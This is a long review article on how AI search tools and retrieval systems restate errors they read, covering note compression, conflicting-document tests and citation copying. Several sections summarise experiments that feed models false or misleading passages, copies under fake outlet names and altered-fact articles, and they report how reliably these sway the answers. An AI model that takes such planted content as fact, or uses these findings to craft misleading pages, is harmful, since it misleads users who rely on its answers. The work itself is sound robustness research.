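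Lists worked well for negation, with an F1 of 0.91. For attribution, the list was usually right when it found one (precision 0.91) but missed about half of them (recall 0.49). English has few explicit negations, and the negation list was nearly complete after Kwon added three terms, but there are many more ways to indicate that a claim is someone else's. At one point the attribution list contained "said" and "says" but not "say", so it missed "sources say".

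A list of explicit negations would probably miss "Chatbot wrongly says", despite the result for negation. The annotated sentences contain explicit negations such as "not". Kwon points out that such a list misses denials made with verbs such as "lack", with opposites or by implication, and "wrongly" is probably a denial of this kind.

On 200 sentences, half of which contained an attribution, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the word list, and about the same precision. The word list's recall was 0.45 here instead of 0.49 because this sample was smaller. Haiku had to quote the words that showed the attribution, and Kwon counted any unusable reply as a miss, so the recall figure may understate how many attributions the model detected.

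Even so, Haiku 4.5 missed 40% of the attributions, while newer models in Suzgun and colleagues' study correctly handled 95% of other people's false beliefs. Those beliefs were probably easier to attribute, because a phrase like "Mary believes that" names the believer at the start and the question prompts the model to look for one. Political reporters attribute claims in many subtler ways, and Haiku 4.5 is also a small, cheap model. A news article about a chatbot's mistake falls somewhere between these tests, since the headline usually names the chatbot but the sentences quoting it may not.

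Kwon also gave models both the source and the note and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had judged 20 of the 44 real notes misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six of those 20, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. The word-based program caught 19 but raised more false alarms. The models often explained, correctly, that a note preserved "the core fact", but they gave little weight to whether the note still presented the claim as hearsay.

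The same tendency could affect audits that use one language model to check another's answers, as Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews did. Kwon tested only one wording of the question, and a prompt that asked specifically about missing attributions might have worked better.

### What the 55% and 7% measure

Kwon's own follow-up paper misreports two percentages from *FACTWASH*. It says that 55% of the notes from conversations containing hearsay, and 7% of the notes from business email, had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim. In the original paper, these are shares of the bad notes only, 11 of 20 from the conversations and 2 of 29 from email. The other 27 bad notes from email contained claims that were wrong or invented.

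The figures would be much lower as shares of all notes. Kwon's labelling of the email notes produced 94 usable judgements, so the two cases are about 2%. This is only a rough guide, because Kwon deliberately oversampled notes that the program had flagged. If the 20 bad notes from conversations are the same 20 as in the comparison with the language models, then 11 of 44 notes, or 25%, had lost such information. Kwon had also constructed those conversations to contain hearsay.

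Kwon did all the labelling alone, and after relabelling 40 items blind, gave 70% of them the same label. With so few cases and such noisy judgements, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the two collections is large enough to be credible. Attributions get lost in text that contains hearsay. Most sentences on the web are probably more like those in the business emails, which make claims nobody disputes, so the overall rate of lost attributions could be low even if the rate is high on pages that correct an error.

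In Kwon's test on 4,800 machine-written summary sentences, the program flagged 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators had accepted. This is partly because a news summary can leave out "according to the AP" without misleading anyone, just as a sentence about Bing can leave out The Verge. A checker that flags every missing attribution would reject many good answers.

### Labelled fields and parentheses

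The follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), tested whether the form of a note affects what survives compression. Kwon wrote 60 claims, each in two versions with the same information about its source and certainty. One version put that information in parentheses after the claim. The other put it on separate lines labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then had to compress each note together with seven others into a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harder condition. The same model then judged the result without being shown the original note or told which version it came from.

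Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the stance in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with parentheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Each percentage is based on 360 compressed notes, since Kwon ran every claim three times at both lengths. The remaining cases include claims that the model dropped entirely, which do no harm to a reader. The results for Haiku at 25 words separate these from claims that the model kept without their stance.

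| Form of the original note | Stance kept | Stored as plain fact | Claim dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Parentheses | 21% | 28% | 52% |

The middle column shows the outcome that resembles a restated error. Among claims that survived compression, about 20% of those with labelled fields were stated as plain facts, compared with 57% of those with parentheses.

Kwon wrote most of the 60 claims after an earlier set of ten had shown no clear effect, and so could have chosen favourable examples. To check, Kwon wrote 60 more and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The difference was 15.6 points, almost the same as before, and labelled fields did better for 38 claims and worse for one. Kwon also judged 50 of the compressed notes by hand and agreed with the model's verdict on 86% of them.

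The reason for the difference is less clear. Adding labels helped both models, and padding the note with irrelevant words helped neither. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences helped Haiku by 12.5 points but Sonnet by less than one, so wording that helps one model may not help another.

Labelled fields had trouble with claims about which sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team names Helsinki as the office responsible for a client, while the account plan lists Berlin. A single "SOURCE" line has to hold both, and on Sonnet the advantage over parentheses disappeared for claims of this type. There were only seven such claims, but every correction of a chatbot also involves two sources that disagree, the chatbot and the person correcting it. A format with room for only one source could force a model to choose between them.

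### From agent memory to web search

Several differences limit how far Kwon's findings apply to AI search tools. One is that the rates in the second paper depend on compressing eight notes into 12 words, about a word and a half for each, whereas an AI Overview has room for about 13 separate claims. A search tool usually has enough space to keep an attribution, so its failure rate could be much lower than Haiku's.

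The tasks also differ. A memory system writes notes before anyone asks the questions they will be used to answer, and the original conversation may no longer be available when someone relies on them. A search tool has the question before it writes, and its reader can open the cited page. Having the question can make a mistake more likely, though, if the sentence that answers it most directly is the one quoting the chatbot.

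Kwon's claims were mostly rumours, unconfirmed reports and hedged statements, while the pages behind restated errors contain outright denials. A model may treat a denial as part of the content even if it would drop "unconfirmed" as a minor detail. The editor's notes in *LaunderBench* offer some support for this, but Kwon did not test it. Kwon also wrote both papers and the claims, and did the hand labelling. The compression experiments used only two models, both from Anthropic.

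The papers apply more directly to research agents, which read pages, take notes and write a report from those notes. The note-taking compresses the pages, and GPT-4o's summaries in *LaunderBench* lost their warnings in this kind of step. For a search tool that answers in one step from full pages, Kwon's work mainly offers the hypothesis that a denial in a subordinate phrase is easier to lose than one stated separately.

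### When a source supports an answer

Measuring preservation requires a rule for when an answer represents its source correctly. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) supplied one that many later audits build on. Under this rule, a statement *s*, made at time *t*, is "attributable" to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

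A statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". This has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". It also matters when a statement was made, because "Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true only from a certain date onwards.

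For the newspaper article about the town bridge, the test sentence is "According to the newspaper article, the town bridge is closed for repairs until March". Nobody who had read the article would agree with that sentence, because the article is about a chatbot being wrong. "According to the newspaper article, a chatbot told drivers that the bridge was closed" passes the test. An answer may state a claim as fact only if the writer of the cited page believes that claim at least as firmly as the answer states it.

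Bing's answer about Bard fails in the same way. In Endicott's Windows Central article, Bard states without hedging that Google had shut it down. Endicott is equally certain that this is false. "According to Windows Central, Google has shut down Bard" therefore attributes to Windows Central a claim that Endicott reported as Bard's and rejected. Jonathan Turley likewise quotes the accusation against him in his column only to deny it.

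Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail an answer that leaves out important context or has misleading wording, even if it changes only a small detail. Annotators should also ask whether the source's author would accept the answer as an accurate account of what they wrote, a standard borrowed from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. Bing's answer did not meet that standard, since Endicott complained publicly that Bing had made it look as if he had shared fake news.

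Under a looser reading of the definition, a system could cite only the passage with the chatbot's words, because the source can be any part of a document. According to that passage, the bridge is closed. The restated error fails the test only if whoever applies the test reads enough of the page to find out who is speaking.

The other gap concerns articles that report a claim without denying it. If an article says that a company claims to have 850 employees, some people would accept "According to the article, the company has 850 employees", because in everyday speech "according to the article" can include what people quoted in it say. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, which would rule out this reading. Corrections are easier to judge, because even a generous reader would not accept "according to the article" for a claim the article calls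 false.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded the source's accuracy from the test and left source quality to a separate evaluation, so an answer that repeats a hoax page still counts as attributable to that page. If a source reports an error and the answer states that error as fact, the answer fails the test, even when the source is excellent.

People can apply the test fairly consistently. Across four collections of answers, summaries and table descriptions, pairs of trained annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of their judgements about support. When a system wrote news summaries only by copying sentences from the article, annotators judged 99.4% of the summaries they could understand to be supported. Copying is safe as long as the article's writer asserts the copied sentences, but a system that copied the chatbot's words from the bridge article would give a false answer.

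## Laboratory tests with misleading and conflicting documents

A search usually gives the model several pages, which may contradict each other. In some laboratory tests, researchers choose every document the model receives and check which one its answer follows. Most of the false documents in these tests present the falsehood as true, so the results mainly show how easily a bad source can mislead a model. They are weaker evidence about how models handle accurate articles that quote a false claim to reject it.

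### Political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a test called RAGuard from 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They reduced PolitiFact's ratings to true and false, leaving out intermediate ones. About half the claims were true. GPT-4 turned each claim into keywords for a Google search limited to Reddit, which supplied up to ten posts per claim, 16,331 in all.

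GPT-4 then judged each claim using a single post. The researchers labelled the post "supporting" if GPT-4's judgement matched PolitiFact's verdict (16% of posts), "misleading" if it was the opposite (11%), and "unrelated" otherwise.

The "misleading" label covers both false posts that GPT-4 read correctly and accurate posts or opinions that it misread. For example, a post that quoted a candidate's false claim to mock it would be labeled misleading if GPT-4 mistook the quotation for agreement. RAGuard may therefore contain some mistakes of the kind that produce restated errors, but Zeng and colleagues didn't count them separately.

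They tested eight models, from the very small OLMo-1B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. Every prompt that contained a post also included a warning that the post might be irrelevant or incorrect. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Documents supplied | Average accuracy | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 57% | 75% |
| The best-matching post | 62% | 53% | 70% |
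| The five best-matching posts | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| Any post collected for the claim | 53% | 50% | 61% |
| A misleading post collected for the claim | 36% | 27% | 46% |

Every model did worse with posts than without them. With five posts, o4-mini lost half a percentage point, while DeepSeek R1 lost 12. Reddit was the only source, so this doesn't show that search generally makes answers worse. A live search for a famous candidate's claim would probably also find PolitiFact's article, which the test left out.

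The last row is low partly because the researchers selected posts that had led GPT-4 to the wrong answer. But the problem is not limited to GPT-4, since the same posts also misled models from other companies, and most of those models did worse than GPT-4o.

A misleading post seems to do less harm when the model also sees other posts. The best-matching post was misleading for 21% of claims, and the five best matches included at least one misleading post for 45%. Yet average accuracy, excluding DeepSeek R1, was 61% whether the models saw one post or five. Reading several pages may similarly protect an AI search tool from one bad page, as long as the others are better.

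The misreadings that Zeng and colleagues describe are more relevant to restated errors than their accuracy figures are. In one, a model treated a user's complaint, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as evidence that taxes had gone up. This resembles reading a report of an error as an assertion of it, because the model found text on the right subject but ignored that the user was asking a question. In another, a model supported a claim about $300 billion with a post about an unrelated cost of $300 million. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and didn't measure how common each type was.

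They also asked four people to judge 64 of the claims, first without a post and then with one. The posts helped the two who knew little about politics and made little difference to the two experts. With so few people, this shows only that a reader can often avoid being misled by such posts.

### Adding false passages one at a time

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested how the proportion of false documents affects the answer, which RAGuard cannot show. It used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. The accurate passages came from Wikipedia. Llama wrote the false ones, following instructions to sound like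 an encyclopaedia and leave out any warning.

The table shows how often a model gave a wrong answer to a question that it had answered correctly without documents.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 42% |
| One | 42% | 48% |
| Two | 46% | 58% |
| Three | 57% | 56% |

Overall accuracy fell as the share of false passages rose, but GPT-4o made surprisingly many mistakes even when all the passages were accurate (first row). It got 28 of its 74 questions wrong with three accurate passages and 42 wrong with three false ones, only 14 more. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages, which a keyword search had selected, sometimes contained incomplete evidence.

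The results on confidence support this explanation. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each answer as 0 if it was hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with three accurate ones. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with accurate passages averaged at most 0.4, so most were hedged. Many may have said that the passages didn't contain the answer.

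Confidence therefore rose partly because the mistakes changed from failing to answer to stating something false, which still matters to readers. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model answered 86 billion without documents. Given three passages, two of them false, it answered 97 billion without hedging. Even one false passage out of three made GPT-4o's wrong answers 1.2 points more definite.

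Some of the failures with accurate passages could have the same cause as restated errors. Yigit-Sert shortened each Wikipedia passage to its first three or four sentences, which could have removed the rejection from a paragraph that stated a misconception and rejected it later. This could explain only a minority of the failures, because most of the wrong answers were hedged. Reading the 28 sets of passages behind GPT-4o's errors would show whether it happened.

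### Which document the answer follows

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, was an early study of how models choose between conflicting documents. It gave models one document on each side of a disputed question. According to Jiao and colleagues, the models relied on features that made a document look relevant rather than on its credibility. This could lead a model to repeat an error from a page that corrects it, as may have happened with the glue on pizza.

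Real searches return more than two documents, so *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected about nine paragraphs for each of 1,635 yes-or-no questions. One experiment gave each of four models up to ten documents that all opposed the answer the model had given without documents. The documents were either different paragraphs or paraphrases of a single one. The different paragraphs changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and the paraphrases in 70% to 77%.

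All four models changed their answers more often when they saw paraphrases of one argument than when they saw paragraphs making different arguments. With only one or two documents, the different paragraphs changed Llama 3.1 70B's answers more often, but the paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew. The style of the paraphrases may explain part of their advantage, because a language model wrote them and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured text written by a language model.

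Repetition had less effect when Naphade started with one document on each side, though only Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, showed this consistently. A page that contradicts the error might therefore protect a search tool even if several other pages repeat it.

A trustworthy source could also counteract repetition. Schuster and colleagues tested this on 13 open-weight (downloadable) models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models received two tables with conflicting details about an invented person, product or place, each table labelled with an invented source. They generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts.

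Repeating the table from the weaker source reversed this order. When two social media accounts each supplied the same table and a government agency supplied a different one, all 13 models favoured the social media version. They did the same when both copies came from one account. But when a single table named both accounts as its source, the models still favoured the government's table. The average preference shifted by 34 points for two tables from two accounts, 30 for two tables from one account, and 6 for a single table naming two accounts.

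These models therefore responded more to how often the text appeared than to how many sources supported it. The test measured the probability of choosing A or B without letting the models reason first, so it may exaggerate the problem for current search tools.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) tested the effect of repeated text separately from the effect of the number of news outlets. They showed four models one or more news reports of a false claim and asked whether the claim was true. The claims were about invented people, so the models had no other information about them. Each figure in the table is the share of 80 false claims that a model accepted.

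| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three invented outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Three different wordings, three invented outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

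Llama accepted almost none of the claims when the text came from a single outlet, however often it was repeated, but accepted 71% when the same text carried three outlets' names. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, repetition by one account was enough, but their models had to choose between two conflicting versions, while Llama only had to accept or reject one claim. The effect of repetition evidently varies across models and tasks.

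Using the names of well-known news outlets didn't help either. phi4 and Gemini Pro were less likely to accept identical text under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News than under those of three invented outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that word-for-word agreement between rival news agencies may have looked suspicious.

Copies and retellings can appear soon after a chatbot error becomes news, as they did with Jonathan Turley's column and Sean Endicott's article. If a model drops the denial from each copy, several outlets appear to be making the same claim. That arrangement raised Llama's acceptance from 6% to 71%. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could add little. Whether such agreement persuades a model is a separate question from when it should count as evidence.

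Newer small models may also give copies too much weight. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 three reports from each of two sources and told it how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When those reports were exact copies, telling Haiku to count each source once brought its estimates closer to the correct probability, so it had probably counted the copies more than once without that instruction.

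What a model learned in training offers some protection. When Metales and colleagues used false claims about well-known facts, three differently worded reports led phi4 to accept the claim in 25% of cases, Gemini Pro in 31% and Gemini Flash in 51%. For claims about the invented people, the rates were 97% or more. But the models accepted true updates to what they had learned only slightly more often than false claims, in 28% to 53% of cases. A report that a famous product has closed looks like an ordinary update, and a model that rejected such reports would also miss real closures.

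Naphade concludes that larger models are harder to move from the answers they learned in training, but the figures are less clear. The paper defines its measure as the average size of the change in a model's estimate, ignoring direction, and gives 0.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B. That equals the change in Llama's average estimate, where increases and decreases cancel out. The 0.7-point figure is also hard to reconcile with Llama changing its answer on 12% of questions.

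The order of the documents had a smaller effect. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that agreed with it came before the one that disagreed.

Naphade removed one document at a time to find the one that most affected Llama's answer. When asked, Llama identified that document only 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for picking one of the nine at random. Bing's list of sources for its answers about Bard is therefore weak evidence of which page caused its error.

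### Testing pages that reject the claim

These experiments mostly compare pages that make conflicting claims. Even when a false document expresses some doubt, its writer usually still stands behind the claim. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) wrote false company documents with phrases such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard" for *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A page about a chatbot's mistake contains the same kind of false sentence, but its writer rejects it.

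The closest test is Jiao and colleagues' experiment with an editor's note. The note almost always stopped models from overstating the claim, but it didn't state that the claim was false, and the other pages still repeated the claim without qualification. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real incidents of circular reporting and added a label for answers that gave evidence against the claim. Those incidents are closer to restated errors, but the sample is small and hand-picked, and the stories may have appeared in a model's training data.

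A more direct experiment would start with many false claims about invented places and people, and several pages about each claim. For the town bridge, the first page would state, "The town bridge is closed until March." The second would report without comment, "A chatbot told drivers that the town bridge is closed until March." The third would add that the chatbot was wrong and the bridge is open. The fourth would say only that the bridge is open.

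The researchers would give a model one, three, five or ten pages of one version and record whether the model stated the false claim as fact, attributed it to a source, denied it or gave no answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) already uses part of this design, with up to five copies, paraphrases or different documents per question. Also varying the writer's stance would separate two explanations that existing tests can't.

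| What each added page does | If the model follows stance, the false answer becomes | If the model counts mentions, the false answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim | More common | More common |
| Reports it without comment | Slightly more common, or no different | More common |
| Reports and rejects it | Less common | More common |

The last row matters most for restated errors. If models count how often a claim is mentioned, every new article about a chatbot's mistake makes the problem worse, as Lopatto joked about the glue, but if they follow the stance each article takes on the claim, more coverage helps.

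The evidence is mixed on whether models count mentions of a claim or follow each document's stance on it. Schuster and colleagues' models were swayed by repeated text, which suggests counting. Naphade's models correctly identified which side a document supported at least 76% of the time, which suggests that they can often follow stance, though those documents argued openly for yes or no. The editor's notes and the better answers after Full Fact's corrections also favour stance. Current large models probably follow a plain denial when they receive it, while small models, which are cheaper to run on many pages, are more likely to count mentions.

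If models handled the fourth version of the page better than the third, that would show that quoting the chatbot's error does measurable harm. Journalists might then write more effective corrections by stating the truth without repeating the falsehood.

The experiment would also need the third version in two forms, a full page and a passage containing only the chatbot's sentence. If a model answered correctly from the full page but not from the passage, the fault would lie in how the system selects text. The experiment should test both forms with a neutral question ("Is the bridge open?") and one that assumes the error ("How long will the bridge be closed?").

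A test would also have to include well-supported true claims, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting everything. Jiao and colleagues included such controls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 79% of them. Some of its rejections mentioned the pages' web addresses, which used the placeholder ending ".example". Pages that look artificial can therefore make a model seem more careful than it would be with real search results.

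The number of claims tested also limits how precisely a failure rate can be estimated. Three of Jiao and colleagues' models made no mistakes on 100 weakly sourced claims, but the true failure rate could still have been as high as 4%. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a product with more than a billion users, even one failure in 1,000 answers about corrected errors could mislead many people.

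## When does repeated coverage count as evidence?

When five web pages repeat a claim, how much a reader should trust it depends on each page's likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the page would exist if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would exist if the claim were false. Suppose a local website would post a closure notice 50% of the time if the town bridge were closed, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it were open. A notice on the site then has a ratio of 10. A page with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the claim, and a page with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

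The ratio multiplies the odds. A 1% chance that the bridge is closed means odds of 1 to 99, and a page with a ratio of 10 changes them to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A reader can multiply the ratios of several pages together only if the pages are independent sources, meaning that their writers learned of the matter separately. Someone who copies another site's notice would have copied it whether or not the bridge was closed, so the copy has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds for a reader who has already seen the original.

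### Five pages about the bridge

Suppose the bridge has a 1% chance of being closed, and a search finds five pages containing the sentence "The town bridge is closed for repairs until March." The table uses invented ratios to show how much the updated chance of closure depends on where the pages came from.

| What the five pages are | Odds that the bridge is closed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent assertions, each with ratio 10 | 1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 | 99.9% |
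| Reports of one chatbot answer with ratio 1.5 | 1/99 × 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Reports of the same answer, with one checked denial (ratio 1/20) | 1/99 × 1.5 × 1/20 | 0.08% |

The ratio of 1.5 for the chatbot's answer would be right if the chatbot gave this answer for about 30% of closed bridges and 20% of open ones. The ratio of 1/20 for the denial would be right if the council, after checking, denied a closure for 80% of open bridges and 4% of closed ones. All five pages repeat the same denial, so it counts once. The chatbot's exact ratio matters little, because even if it were 10, the denial would bring the chance of a closure down to 0.5%.

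A reader who arrives at 99.9% instead of 0.08% has made two mistakes, either of which can happen without the other. They have counted copies as independent reports and read a denial as support.

Suppose the five pages report the chatbot's answer without comment. A reader who recognises them as reports but multiplies by the ratio of 1.5 once for each page gets a 7.1% chance that the bridge is closed, when the correct figure is still 1.5%. Copies can also make a denial look stronger than it is. Counting the council's denial five times would leave a chance of about one in 200 million that the bridge is closed, which is far too low if the council made a mistake. The false "fact check" that Kyle Kingsbury found could gain credibility in the same way if other sites copied it.

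A single page is enough for a reader to mistake a denial for support. If the reader treats the newspaper's correction as a closure notice with a ratio of 10, the estimated chance is 9.2%, more than 100 times too high. Bing's false answer about Bard may have involved only this mistake, because Sean Endicott's article alone could have produced it. After Bing's answer about Jonathan Turley, readers could easily make the other mistake too, because Bing listed retellings of his column as if they were further sources. Removing duplicates won't stop a tool from misreading the page that remains.

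### Why search makes both mistakes likelier

A page that debunks a claim usually repeats it, so it shares words with any question that assumes the claim is true. For example, "How long will the town bridge be closed?" matches the newspaper's correction better than the council's general page about roads. Memon and West point out that traditional search engines rank pages by relevance, not reliability, and let people compare the links themselves. An AI search tool makes that comparison for them, and its top result may be a denial that it has to interpret correctly.

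The number of pages that mention a closure is also weaker evidence when a reader finds them by searching for it. Coming across five mentions by chance might be a good reason to wonder whether the bridge was closed. But once the chatbot's mistake has become news, a search for the closure will find pages that mention it whether or not it is real. The number of matching pages then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the reader has to look at what the pages say about the claim.

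In a data void, such as the one around ChatGPT's accusation against Turley, all the search results can share one origin, and a tool that counts them will find no disagreement.

AI search tools sometimes answer questions about invented things even when no web page supports the answer. In early 2024, Memon and West asked Perplexity and Arc Search about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a theory that doesn't exist. Both tools described it confidently and supplied false citations. A traditional search engine would typically have reported no match. If journalists then wrote about the invented theory, their articles would be the first real pages about it that later searches could find.

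A careful reader also considers pages that ought to exist but don't. If the council posts a notice for 90% of closures and never posts one for an open bridge, a missing notice has a likelihood ratio of 1/10 for closure. Search results contain only pages that exist, so a tool can use a missing notice as evidence only if it has information that the council normally posts one.

### When another page adds evidence

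Coverage adds evidence when the writer would have published something different if the claim were false. If a chatbot says a bridge is closed, a reporter who drives there will describe what is there, whether an open road or a barrier, but a writer who only rephrases the chatbot's answer will produce the same article either way.

Turley's denial was weak evidence that ChatGPT's accusation was false, because nearly anyone accused of harassment would deny it, guilty or not. The Washington Post's failed search for the article ChatGPT had cited was much stronger evidence, because the newspaper would almost certainly have found the article if it existed. The result of that search also did not depend on Turley's honesty or the accuracy of ChatGPT's output.

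Many articles fall between a fresh check and a copy. Two reporters may interview the same witness, and each may misunderstand something. Shao and colleagues used a simple model to calculate how much weight such reports deserve. A source is right or wrong about a yes-or-no question, and three reports pass on its answer, each with some chance of misreporting it. Each report is correct 65% of the time. They vary the correlation between the reports, meaning how closely one report's correctness depends on another's. The last column of the table applies their weights to a claim with a 50% chance of being true.

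| Correlation between the reports | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Three reports are worth less than two independent ones if the correlation between them is even 0.3. Another interview with the same witness can show that the first reporter understood the story, but not that the witness was right. Similarly, screenshots of the chatbot's answer about the bridge from five people are good evidence that the chatbot gave that answer, but they add almost nothing to the evidence that the bridge is closed.

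Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of 150 linked pairs that they labelled, 52 carried the same news agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches that shared only standard text, such as login notices, but removing such text left the overall share at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because many of the articles' near-copies were not in the sample.

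A rewritten copy can be hard to recognise. Metales and colleagues measured the share of names, figures and quotations in an article that did not appear in an earlier article about the same event. The median was 68% when the two articles were independent and 57% when they had the same source. Journalists who rewrite an agency story often add details of their own, so new details are only a weak sign that somebody checked the central claim.

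Asking a second chatbot is often a poor check too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI agents that share the same type of model or the same retrieved documents provide less independent information than their separate messages suggest. The paper also reports that models adopt another system's error more often when they already find it plausible. A second chatbot may therefore be especially likely to accept a mistake it could have made itself.

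Chatbots from different companies can also favour the same sources. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, 2026) gave eleven models from three companies sets of 30 research papers and let them cite up to ten. They hid the citation counts and replaced the authors' names. One shared pattern explained 68% to 73% of the variation in the models' preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same one. Eight human experts showed no similar preference, though one of them did most of the work. The papers all concerned one technical subject, so the result may not apply to news. Still, it is a reason not to count two chatbots citing the same page as two independent judgements of its quality.

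### Greenberg's study of medical citations

Even without AI, researchers have turned weak claims into accepted facts by citing one another. Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) examined the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in a disease called inclusion body myositis. He mapped the citations among all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed this belief.

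*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes Greenberg's three main findings. Authors neglected papers that weakened or refuted the belief, which he called citation bias. Papers with no data on the question spread the belief further, which he called amplification. Some authors turned a hypothesis into a fact simply by citing it, a form of what he called invention.

Amplification is like counting copies of a report as separate witnesses. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) reports that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. A reader who counted those two as separate experiments would have counted the same evidence twice. Invention resembles a tool dropping "the chatbot said", because both make a claim seem more certain without new evidence. Citation bias differs from misreading a denial because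 an author can leave out a critical paper without misreading it.

The Scholarly Kitchen's summary wrongly describes the belief as being about muscle damage in Alzheimer's patients. Greenberg studied a belief about patients with inclusion body myositis, a different disease.

Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where researchers sometimes used them to justify funding requests. He showed that the belief had more authority than its evidence supported, but not that it was false.

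Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation map of 72 studies, most of them about surgery to remove colorectal cancer that had spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily but cited a paper questioning the operation's effectiveness only twice. That alone doesn't prove bias, because researchers may have good reasons to ignore a paper. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced citations for two popular claims through 764 documents for one and 2,926 for the other. It looked for chains that ended in a document that gave no source for the claim or didn't make the claim at all. The same method would expose a restated AI error, because the chain would end at a chatbot's answer.

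### Simulations of AI text returning to search

AI search tools could repeat this process much faster than medical journals, because a new page can reach an AI answer in under 90 minutes. Several simulations from 2026 model what happens when AI-written text becomes a source for later answers.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. GPT-5-nano then combined those pages into 20 new articles per question, written to rank well in search. When the new articles made up 67% of the available pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten places. The share of correct answers stayed near 68% with keyword ranking and rose slightly, to 70%, when a language model did the ranking.

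Accuracy held up because the AI articles were fairly good. About 67% of them agreed with the reference answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. But the articles drew on the same originals, so ten agreeing results were no longer ten independent sources. A user who checked only whether the answers were accurate would not notice this.

Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately altered facts. When these made up 67% of the pages, they filled 19% of the top ten places under keyword ranking, and accuracy fell by about 2.6 percentage points. The language model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten. Yu and colleagues did not add the system's answers to the pool, so the experiment shows AI text entering search results but not a loop in which the system's answers feed later searches.

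Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated the loop. They gave a model pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited and asked it the same question ten times. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became sources for the next round. For questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", Druck and Smith called the answers "collapsed" when all ten named the same people or things. The table gives their results for 101 such questions with GPT-5.2 Chat.

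| How the model's articles joined its sources | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced all the sources in each round | 3% | 88% |
| Replaced one source in each round | 3% | 88% |
| Joined the original pages in a searchable pool | 2% | 77% |

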